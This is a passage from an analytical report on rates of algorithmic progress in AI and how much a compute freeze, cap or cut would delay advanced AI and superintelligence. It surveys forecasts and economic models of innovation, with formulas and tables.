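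Even on a single test, estimates of how much algorithms have improved depend on the score chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. If researchers choose an easy target, old methods can reach it with only a little more compute than new ones, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. Old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem responsible for nearly all the progress.

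Statistical assumptions can have an equally large effect. The 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which Ho calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower, or could make it faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues got 2.7-fold a year when they estimated k from all models together, and 20-fold when they fitted compute and date in one regression. Comparing individual models directly can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute, a trend that would produce a gain of about 240 million-fold if it continued for a year.

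Ho nevertheless thinks algorithms probably improve severalfold a year, since quite different methods support that estimate. As a check, he compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same compute to train. The newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

### Byrnes's lower estimate for the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes thinks the usual figures give a false impression of steady invention (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). He divides progress into five categories. He presents his numbers as rough guesses and says he has never trained a large language model.

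| Source of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | Model design, training settings | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer and its basic settings |
| Longer inputs | Ways to process long texts with less memory | Very important, but hard to quantify |
| Engineering for particular hardware | Faster code, less precise arithmetic | Large at first, then limited by a ceiling |
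| Data | Expert-written text, filtering, distillation | Improves the best models by an unknown amount |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Important, but not an efficiency gain |

The first row works out at about 30% a year. Byrnes allows a gain of up to threefold for designs that activate only part of a model for each word, less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes together, and another twofold for improvements he hasn't examined in detail. Multiplied together, these gains come to about ninefold.

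To explain why others find much faster progress, he relies on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper led by Hans Gundlach. Extrapolating from small experiments, it attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as compute grows: the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. If a company adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger ones, the usual methods would record new algorithmic progress every year. A separate question, central to estimating the effect of a pause, is whether such gains would continue without growing compute.

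Byrnes also challenges Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, seven years would bring a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds implausible. A commenter pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the previous seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its efficiency in using them drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. Their work looks like a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider's estimate of compute growth already includes that gain. Multiplying the two figures would overstate the speed of progress without a pause.

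Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from the learning algorithm, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the estimate of threefold a year, even though nanochat is a case of catch-up.

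Readers raised two objections to applying his 30% to all algorithmic progress. One listed 15 recent techniques that Gundlach's experiments hadn't tested, including a training method called Muon that might double efficiency on its own. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the experiments covered developments only up to mid-2023 and that several later ones were important. Another reader argued that training models to reason does count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks this training. Ho's survey puts that gain at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. The 30% is therefore a plausible rate for one part of algorithmic progress but probably far too low for the whole.

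### Which rate applies during a pause

Catch-up rates are useful for questions about capabilities that already exist. If a current model could help someone build a weapon, governments would want to know how soon a small group could train an equivalent. At Scher's median of 16-fold progress a year, inspectors would have to lower MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips to one after one year. At threefold progress a year, they would have to do so after about two and a half years.

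These rates come from a period when stronger models kept appearing and other developers could learn from them. During an effective pause, the best available teacher model would be the strongest one that existed when the pause began. Distillation could bring smaller models closer to that level but not past it, and it would help less as they approached it.

The frontier rate is the one that matters for superintelligence, or anything else that nobody has built. The estimates of 4.5-fold and sixfold a year come closest to measuring it, though threefold and tenfold are also reasonable assumptions. In the earlier example of a compute freeze with a 1,000-fold gap remaining, tenfold progress would shorten the wait from 6.3 years to three. Byrnes's 30% would lengthen it to 26 years, but only if data, engineering and new kinds of training contributed nothing, which he doesn't claim.

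If the cap is far below the frontier, the wait depends on both rates. In the earlier example, a cap 500 times below the frontier meant a 12-year wait at threefold progress. If developers regained the old frontier at the catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, doing so would take 2.2 years instead of 5.7, and the whole wait would fall to about 8.5 years. This assumes that the methods used to catch up would also help developers go further. A small model that learned from a stronger one may match it even if developers have found no better way to train the next model. If all the extra speed came from such copying, developers would reach the old frontier sooner but would still need the full 12 years to build the more advanced system.

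## How much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute

Researchers measured all these rates of algorithmic progress during years when developers were also buying far more compute. Estimates of how long advanced AI would take to arrive under a pause depend above all on how much of that progress would have happened with a fixed stock of chips.

### "Years at best, not decades"

In December 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated what had driven a decade of progress in image recognition. They attributed about 45% of it to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. A reader who discussed the study online argued from this split that a pause would delay advanced AI by "years at best, not decades". The reader reasoned that most proposals would stop only very large training runs, whereas researchers find better algorithms by running many small ones. On this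 argument, even a permanent ban on larger runs would leave about half of all progress intact and at most double the time to advanced AI.

The argument depends on s, the share of the usual speed of algorithmic progress that remains during a pause, being 1. It also depends on advanced AI being fairly close, because doubling the wait adds only five years if the wait is five years, but 20 if it is 20.

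Another reader replied that comparisons between models from different years cannot show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because compute causes algorithmic progress. The reader argued that good ideas are plentiful, and that researchers learn which ones work by using a lot of compute for trial and error. The reader's example was the residual network, a design for image recognition in which some connections skip layers. The reader said researchers had the idea by 1989 but could do nothing useful with it on the hardware of the time.

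Compute and methods improved together in nearly every year that the studies cover, so fitting a curve to release dates can't show how much the better methods depended on more compute. Researchers might have found the transformer and its successors just as soon with the computers of 2012, or they might have needed each larger stock of chips to make the next discoveries.

One of the study's authors described a related weakness in the same discussion. The study's statistical model treats compute and better algorithms as substitutes, so developers can always make up for less of one with more of the other. The author said that nothing in the data supported this choice. Developers have mostly combined compute and methods in similar proportions, and within that range a model in which progress requires both would fit about as well. The author therefore advised against applying the study's model to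 systems with an unusual mix of compute, data and methods for their date. Ten years into a freeze that began in 2027, every new system would have such a mix, because it would combine 2037 methods with 2027 compute.

The reader who had started the exchange answered that experiments would continue under a ban on large runs, because compute for small ones would keep getting cheaper. The reader added that researchers who design more efficient transformers already work mostly with small experiments and can extrapolate from them quite well to large runs. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the pause is a ban on larger runs or a freeze on compute. Another participant said that the frontier moves very fast, so experiments that look small by comparison still use a tremendous amount of compute.

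Growing compute could help algorithmic progress in two ways. It increases the benefit of scale-dependent improvements, and it allows the large experiments that researchers may need to find new methods or confirm that they work. The first can happen without the second, since a method's benefit may grow with scale even though its inventors needed only a few chips to find it.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

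*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses experiments to look for scale-dependent improvements. Hans Gundlach and his colleagues trained many small language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They first changed one part of a transformer at a time, such as the way it encodes word order or the procedure that adjusts its parameters during training, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes cut the required compute by less than half. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older design with a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold reduction.

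The team then trained models of increasing size to see how the savings change with scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017, and fitted this equation to the best results of each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C the training compute and A a constant. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

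Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage grows with scale, and the fitted curves imply that it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the advantage was about eightfold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. The curves imply a 77-fold advantage at the amounts of compute common in 2017. A version of the transformer with several parts returned to their early forms had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern value, so the newer parts help by a similar factor at every size.

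The other scale-dependent improvement is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The Kaplan rule of 2020 led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases model size and the amount of text in equal proportion. The two rules do about equally well for fairly small runs, but the Kaplan rule wastes more compute as runs grow. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule needs 3.7 times less compute than one who follows the Kaplan rule to reach the same performance.

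The team estimates that, at that scale, replacing the LSTM with a transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, while all the improvements that help equally at every scale cut it by a factor of only 2.6. The Chinchilla correction brings the total to about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose benefits depend on scale, together account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the work, put the share at 91% when summarizing an earlier version, which extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2025.

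These estimates are extrapolated from small experiments. The biggest runs used very roughly 10^17 FLOP, and the estimate for 2023 is for about 100,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the exponents is a quarter larger or smaller, and the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be from 485 to almost 36,000. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total across that range. The LSTM might also scale better than it appears to, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. The experiments also leave out improvements in data.

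Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's earlier figures to estimate algorithmic progress at constant compute. Between 2017 and 2025, better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 21,400 for developers whose training runs grew along the historical trend. The factor would have been 155 for a developer who kept training at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every seven months with growing compute and would have doubled every 13 months at constant compute. By this measure, s is about one half.

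Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. Forethought reports that it cut the compute needed by a factor of about six at 10^15 FLOP and 28 at 10^17, which implies around 60 at 10^18. All other advances then account for less than a threefold gain in eight years, about a tenth of the usual rate of progress. If a pause happened to include another invention as important as the transformer, s might be one half, but otherwise it might be closer to 0.1, at least for progress in predicting text.

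A freeze starting now would hold compute far above 10^18 FLOP, and Forethought thinks this could change the estimate in either direction. It pictures possible improvements as separate pools that become available one after another as compute grows. Progress at constant compute was slower than the usual figures suggest, so simple extrapolation implies slow progress in a freeze. But the pools that become available around 10^27 FLOP may offer more progress than the earlier ones, in which case past progress is a poor guide. Developers who had just reached a new scale when the freeze began might spend several productive years finding out what works at that scale before their progress slowed.

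The past gains are uncertain too. For example, estimates differ on how much compute mixture-of-experts models save by activating only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and his colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two other studies, one with a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other with a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the saving grows with compute.

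These figures cover only text prediction, while much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which teaches models to reason. Forethought expects this progress to depend on scale too, because a model must already solve some of the problems before training can reward it, and small models stop improving earlier. Nobody has measured the effect cleanly. Filtering the training data, by contrast, may help less as compute grows.

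If most improvements need growing compute, a fixed cap on training runs will stay effective longer than the threefold yearly figure implies, and Forethought concludes that governments would have less need to ban research. Plans that let training compute grow while holding back algorithms, such as Plan A, would be harder to carry out, because larger runs make powerful methods easier to notice. For example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

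### The compute researchers need to find new methods

Small experiments can mislead researchers about methods that matter at large scale. The mistaken Kaplan rule went uncorrected for two years, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this may be partly because the error made little difference until training runs became huge. Gundlach's team adds that some methods might reduce performance in small tests and improve it only in large ones.

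*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers have used to develop new methods. Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the total compute used for the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware they ran on. The table gives some examples, with hardware speed expressed as the equivalent number of H100s.

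| Method | What it does | Year | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | New model design | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes word order | 2021 | 10^20 | 1 |
| FlashAttention | Uses chip memory more efficiently | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla rule | Balances model size and training text | 2022 | 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention | Saves memory on long texts | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Unknown |
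| Sequence parallelism | Spreads training over many chips | 2022 | Negligible | 350 |

A quarter of the methods took almost no training compute. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Several still needed dozens or hundreds of fast chips at once.

About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if a law had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By his figures, each of the 36 took less than 10^24 FLOP in total, so MIRI's proposed ban on runs above that size would not have blocked any of them. Two-thirds took less than 10^22 FLOP, the draft agreement's threshold for monitoring. This helps explain why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as hardware.

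Counting innovations gives a minor efficiency gain the same weight as the transformer, which accounts for most of the gains that Gundlach's team could explain. The transformer was the most valuable scale-dependent improvement and among those that took the least compute to discover. Its inventors used hardware less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The next most valuable improvement, from the Chinchilla researchers, was among those that took more compute, about 2,600 times as much as the transformer's inventors used.

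These discoveries probably took more compute than the published experiments used, because those experiments don't include failed attempts, the earlier research behind each paper or many of the later tests at larger scale. But Barnett also points out that researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to use less of it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, drop weak ideas sooner and look for methods that take less compute to test.

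Among innovations that took significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the hardware researchers used became about 2.1 times faster each year. Both grew faster than chips became cheaper. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical new method will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

Whether the trend implies a slowdown under a compute freeze depends on whether researchers needed the extra compute to make progress. Suppose they did, and each year's worth of progress takes 2.5 times as much compute as the one before. With compute fixed, the second year's worth would take 2.5 years and the third more than six. Researchers would make three years' worth of progress in a ten-year freeze and only four in a 26-year freeze, which puts s at 0.3 and 0.15 respectively. If they didn't need the extra compute, the trend gives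 no reason to expect a slowdown.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the value of small experiments

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, makes a stronger claim for the importance of compute. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab divided methods into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. On a small version of GPT-2, three methods from the first group together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Published estimates of the savings from the most important compute-dependent methods are 10- to 50-fold or more, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to compute-dependent methods.

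Josephson's example of progress with limited hardware is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained while export controls restricted its access to the best chips. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. DeepSeek made up the difference with better methods, but the most important of them work best at scale. He expects hardware limits to slow progress but not stop it.

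DeepSeek's success shows that a company with a restricted supply of chips can still improve its methods quickly. It is weaker evidence about what researchers could do without large experiments, because the research behind two of those methods used more than 10^23 FLOP each, according to Barnett's catalogue. DeepSeek could also learn from competitors with more chips.

A critic of the Chicago study rejected its claim that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop. The transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention, a way to save memory when running a model, all began with experiments of around 10^19 FLOP, or about an hour on one H100. The critic argued that a method's benefit can grow predictably with scale, so researchers could recognise its value by extrapolating carefully from small runs. Multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method the Chicago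 team tested, and they measured its effect on training, although its purpose is to make finished models cheaper to run.

Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress came up earlier, similarly objects that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though there are now fewer runs at the true frontier. Josephson answers that the "small" experiments of leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal methods that depend on scale. Both could be right about today's companies. A freeze would still allow those mid-sized experiments, but a strict limit on hardware would not.

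The critic still expected a shortage of compute to slow research considerably, and guessed that algorithms would improve about half as fast if the same researchers had a fifth of the compute. The critic assumed that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of experiment compute, which would make research about 2.2 times slower. Using an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.5, as inferred from survey answers, would make it 2.0 times slower.

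This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it describes a sudden cut in compute. Under a freeze, research would continue at its old speed at first and fall behind gradually as it missed each year's usual growth in experiment compute. Applying the square-root rule to ten years of missing growth would predict a near standstill. That is too pessimistic, because slower progress would also leave researchers with easier improvements still to find.

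### A plausible range for s

If a pause kept companies from training larger models, they might shift money and staff toward finding better methods, and more groups could afford to compete at the frontier. But lower profits would leave less money for research, and researchers would have weaker AI assistants than they would without a pause. None of these studies measures how much these effects would offset one another.

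For a compute freeze, values of s between about 0.25 and 0.75 seem reasonable. A higher value is plausible because some discoveries, such as the transformer, took little compute, and because better data also brings gains. Two facts favour a lower value: a few scale-dependent methods account for most of the gains, and experiments need more and more compute. A value of 1 would require that researchers could find nearly all improvements with the compute they already have, and that those improvements would be worth as much without larger runs. The MIT experiments make the second condition doubtful. A value of 0.1 would fit a long freeze in which nobody invented anything comparable to the transformer and progress in data and reasoning also slowed sharply.

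If only larger runs were banned, s would probably be in the upper half of the range or above it, because experiment compute could keep growing. With a cap far below the frontier, s would more likely be in the lower half, because researchers have already explored those scales for years and could not test new methods above the cap. Progress could also slow over time, with algorithms improving at nearly full speed for the first year or two of a freeze and much more slowly after ten years.

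Closing the worked example's 1,000-fold gap under a freeze would take 8.4 years if s averages 0.75 and 25 years if it averages 0.25. That is about six to 22 years longer than without a freeze.

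## What formal models predict if compute stops growing

The range of 0.25 to 0.75 for s was a judgement about the average speed of algorithmic progress over a whole freeze. Models from the economics of innovation calculate how the speed changes from year to year. In these models, a compute freeze hardly slows algorithmic progress at first but slows it a great deal later. The models differ in how quickly the slowdown sets in, by enough to turn a ten-year wait into a 40-year one.

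### Time horizons and the growth of compute

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute used for AI also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the first trend if the second one slowed. Their model has two equations:

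Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the accumulated gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how fast A rises. E is experiment compute, and λ measures how much faster algorithms improve when researchers have more of it. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in the earlier scaling law, measures diminishing returns. Each 10% improvement takes the same amount of research if β is 0, and more than the last if β is positive.

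The economist Charles Jones proposed the second equation in 1995 to describe innovation in general. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, because the extra compute exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding improvements. If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

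The proportional rule requires F to be a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and his co-authors tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales and fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. This slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models did a little worse than the line predicted, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest ones. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

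This is decent support for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although it comes from only two model families and the team doesn't consider it decisive. It doesn't test the second equation, which is the one that matters for a pause, because the models in each family share the same algorithms. Comparing them can't show how much the discovery of better algorithms depends on compute.

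To turn the rule into a forecast, the team used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029, but the slowdown would delay this to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because developers make more of the necessary progress after the slowdown has begun.

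These delays come from a modest change that no government ordered, in which compute keeps growing. They may be too short. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that returns to compute would fall gradually, as they might given the levelling-off among the largest models, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

### Extending the equation to a freeze

The paper does not cover the case where compute stops growing. Its proportional rule would give a growth rate of zero, but the rule describes only the long run, and progress would take years to slow to nearly zero. A short derivation, which is not in the paper, shows how long a given amount of progress would take in the meantime.

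Under a freeze, E^λ is a constant. Let A equal 1 when the freeze begins, and let g be the growth rate of A at that moment. The second equation becomes

dA/dt = g × A^(1−β)

so the growth rate at any later time is g/A^β. With β at 0.4, for example, progress runs at 40% of its original speed once algorithms have become ten times better, and at 16% once they have become 100 times better. Because training compute is frozen as well, algorithms have to close the whole remaining gap G by themselves. Rearranging the equation and integrating from A = 1 to A = G gives

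t = (G^β − 1) / (β × g)

For threefold yearly progress, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. As β approaches 0, the formula becomes the earlier one, in which algorithms improve at full speed. The table shows the wait in years for several gap sizes.

| β | G = 10 | G = 100 | G = 1,000 | G = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 16.8 | 33 |
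| 0.4 | 3.4 | 12 | 34 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 16 | 56 | 180 |

Diminishing returns alone can therefore turn six years into several decades. For a gap of 1,000, the range of 0.25 to 0.75 for s corresponds to a β between about 0.34 and 0.08.

The earlier conclusion that a tenfold error in the gap adds or removes a few years assumes that progress runs at a constant speed. The table shows that with strong diminishing returns, the size of the gap and the freeze's start date both matter a great deal. In the worked example with β at 0.4, a freeze holds off advanced AI for 34 years if it starts in 2027, when the gap is 1,000, but for less than three years if it starts in 2029, when the gap is about seven.

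### How strong diminishing returns are

Usually β is positive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. For AI, they estimate that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year. In Jones's model, equal growth rates mean λ/β is about 1.

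That estimate fixes β only in relation to λ, which here covers all research inputs together (people, experiments and AI assistance). If doubling every input doubles the speed of progress, λ and β are both 1. Closing a 1,000-fold gap with frozen inputs would then take about 900 years, though this isn't a forecast, since Jones's equation leaves out nearly everything that could change over centuries. If doubling the inputs raises the speed by only a third, λ and β are both about 0.4 and the wait is 34 years. Weaker returns to research inputs shorten the wait because progress has been fast in the past. If all that extra compute and staff did little to help, improvements can't have been getting much harder to find, and researchers could keep finding them without more of either.

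METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same equation, with β anywhere from 0.3 to 1. Its author, Thomas Kwa, describes his parameter values as educated guesses. With threefold progress and everything frozen, even a β of 0.3 gives a wait of 21 years for a gap of 1,000. Kwa assumes fivefold progress, which would reduce the wait to 14 years.

The wait depends more on the measured rate of algorithmic progress here than it did in the simple calculation. Suppose algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs tripled each year and λ was 0.4. Researchers then got far more progress from the same inputs, so β must be about 0.19 instead of 0.4, and the wait falls from 34 years to six. If we keep the same forecast date for advanced AI without a pause, we have to assume a larger gap, and the wait is then about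 14 years. The rate of algorithmic progress is at least as uncertain as this example suggests. Whitfill and colleagues combine their two equations with METR's data and estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

### Freezing compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It follows AI research through three stages, in which AI systems take over first coding, then *research taste* (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally the whole process of improving AI software. The group stresses that only some of the model's parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

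The model's core is again Jones's equation, with "research effort" in place of experiment compute alone. In a 2026 forum discussion, one of the group's members used Kokotajlo's parameter settings to estimate what would happen if training and experiment compute both stopped growing.

| Compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Further wait for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Early 2030 | 1.3 years |
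| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

If compute stops growing in 2027, the wait for the automated coder would be about four times as long, which matches another participant's informal guess that progress would continue at a quarter of its usual speed. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2044 at the earliest. If compute stops growing in 2029, the remaining wait for the automated coder would be less than twice as long, a delay of only a year, but superintelligence would arrive in about 2035 instead of 2031.

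The member who ran the model also did a simpler calculation. The group used surveys and interviews with AI researchers to estimate that ten times as much experiment compute produces about 2.5 times as much research effort. Experiment compute is now roughly tripling each year, and the group expects that to slow to doubling by 2030. At those rates, new compute multiplies research effort by about 1.55 a year now and would multiply it by about 1.3 a year by 2030.

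People contribute less than compute. The group thinks that a hundred times as many people writing code would only double research effort, which the member rounded up to a tripling to allow for other research staff. The workforce is growing about twofold a year, and this will slow to 1.5-fold, so workforce growth raises research effort by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2 each year. With middle values of 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for people, compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort on a logarithmic scale.

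A freeze removes that 70%, so algorithms eventually improve at about 30% of their usual speed. The slowdown is gradual because researchers keep the compute they have and lose only each year's growth, while the remaining improvements become harder to find. The member estimated that algorithms would improve at about half their usual speed on average over the first 12 years. Growth in training compute normally supplies about half of all progress. During a freeze it would supply none, so overall progress would run at about a quarter of its usual speed.

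The derivation for a freeze gives a similar result if research effort keeps growing by 15% a year as companies hire more people. With threefold algorithmic progress, these growth rates imply a β of about 0.43. Algorithms then improve at 76% of their usual speed after one year, 63% after two, 45% after five and 36% after ten. They average 48% of their usual speed over 12 years, and closing a gap of 1,000 takes 13.5 years. That is close to the 12 years in the AI Futures run, which suggests the result for 2027 depends mainly on these few growth rates rather than on the model's finer details.

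For a freeze starting in 2029, the simple calculation gives a larger slowdown than the full model. In the model, the automated coder is 1.2 years away without a freeze and 2.2 years away with one. Starting from the same 1.2 years, the calculation gives 4.1 years under a freeze. The gap is probably because, in the model, AI systems are doing much more of the research by then and compute is growing more slowly even without a freeze, so a freeze has less effect.

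The dates in these runs already look late compared with the group's own forecasts. If Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 is right, a freeze starting in January 2027 would come only 18 months before the automated coder, which is closer to the 2029 run than the 2027 one. The freeze might then delay the automated coder by one to four years instead of nine. The lower figure assumes the wait nearly doubles, as in the 2029 run, and the higher one comes from the simple calculation.

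### Cutting compute to a tenth

A stricter pause could take away most of the compute that companies already use. Another forum analysis adapts the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect of cutting companies' compute to a tenth, with the cut applied equally to experiments, AI research assistants and final training runs. Its median estimate is that AI would then take about six times as long to get from one milestone to the next while it is automating its own development, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times.

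The baseline is a freeze, in which compute and staff stop growing at the first milestone. In the other scenario, growth stops at the same point and compute also falls to a tenth of its level. If the step from the automated coder to superintelligence would take four years under the freeze, it would take about 24 with the cut.

The analysis had to change how the model counts effective compute, because the usual method gives misleading answers after a sudden cut in compute. That method multiplies all the training compute ever used by the efficiency of today's algorithms. Dividing the total by ten would imply that a company had lost its best model, when it would still have that model and could keep training it. Leaving the total unchanged would also mislead, because the model would then count each new algorithm as improving training runs that finished years earlier.

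In the revised version, each year's training adds to a model's effective compute according to the hardware available and the methods known in that year. Immediately after a tenfold cut, progress falls to a tenth of its previous speed. It then partly recovers, since better methods make each new operation count for more compared with the training already done. Eventually effective compute and algorithms grow at the same rate, and the slowdown settles at

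(r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where r is the factor by which research effort falls. If improvements don't get harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown is simply r. If they get harder extremely quickly, it approaches the full factor of ten. The AI Futures Model assumes that when coding labour is abundant, research effort rises roughly with experiment compute to the power of 0.65, so a tenfold cut reduces effort by a factor of about 4.5. With β at 0.43, the formula gives a slowdown of 5.7, close to the median from the full simulations.

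If governments cut compute two years before the automated coder arrives, while people still do most of the research, the median estimate is a slowdown by a factor of about five. With either timing, the real slowdown may be larger, because the analysis treats AI development as one long training run that companies never have to restart. A new model design can require training from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the hardware.

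Timing matters for cuts in compute as well as for freezes. Someone else used the same framework to model military strikes that destroyed 90% of the leading company's compute and damaged the chip supply chain. In the model, early strikes delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but the delay shrank to six months as the strikes moved closer to the date when superintelligence would have finished training.

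### Why the models disagree

The models share an equation for algorithmic progress but make different assumptions about who does the research and what they need for it.

| Model | Human researchers | AI systems as researchers | Relation between labour and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Left out, except in an appendix | Left out | Only compute matters |
| AI Futures Model | Keep growing in number | Take over coding, then research taste | Each limits what the other can achieve |
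| Tenfold-cut analysis | Stop growing in number | Same as the AI Futures Model | Compute is nearly the only limit |
| METR | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year | Take over a rising share of tasks, never all | Each can make up for the other |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what they assume about growth in the number of human researchers. With β at 0.43 and a gap of 1,000, the wait is 40 years if neither compute nor staff can grow, but 13.5 years if growth in staff keeps adding 15% a year to research effort.

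The shorter figure is hard to believe if only people do the work. Because additional researchers add so little, raising research effort by 15% a year takes about 80% more staff each year, and after 13.5 years the workforce would have grown more than 2,000-fold. If hiring raised research effort for the first five years and then stopped, the wait would be about 21 years.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model, using OpenAI's staff growth of about 60% a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth completely would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 90% in the long run, leaving about 10%. The AI Futures estimate is similar. Algorithmic progress continues at 30% of its speed, and since it supplies about half of all progress, about 15% of overall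 progress remains. The two models therefore differ more about the next decade than about the eventual effect of a freeze, though the Whitfill model covers only the long run.

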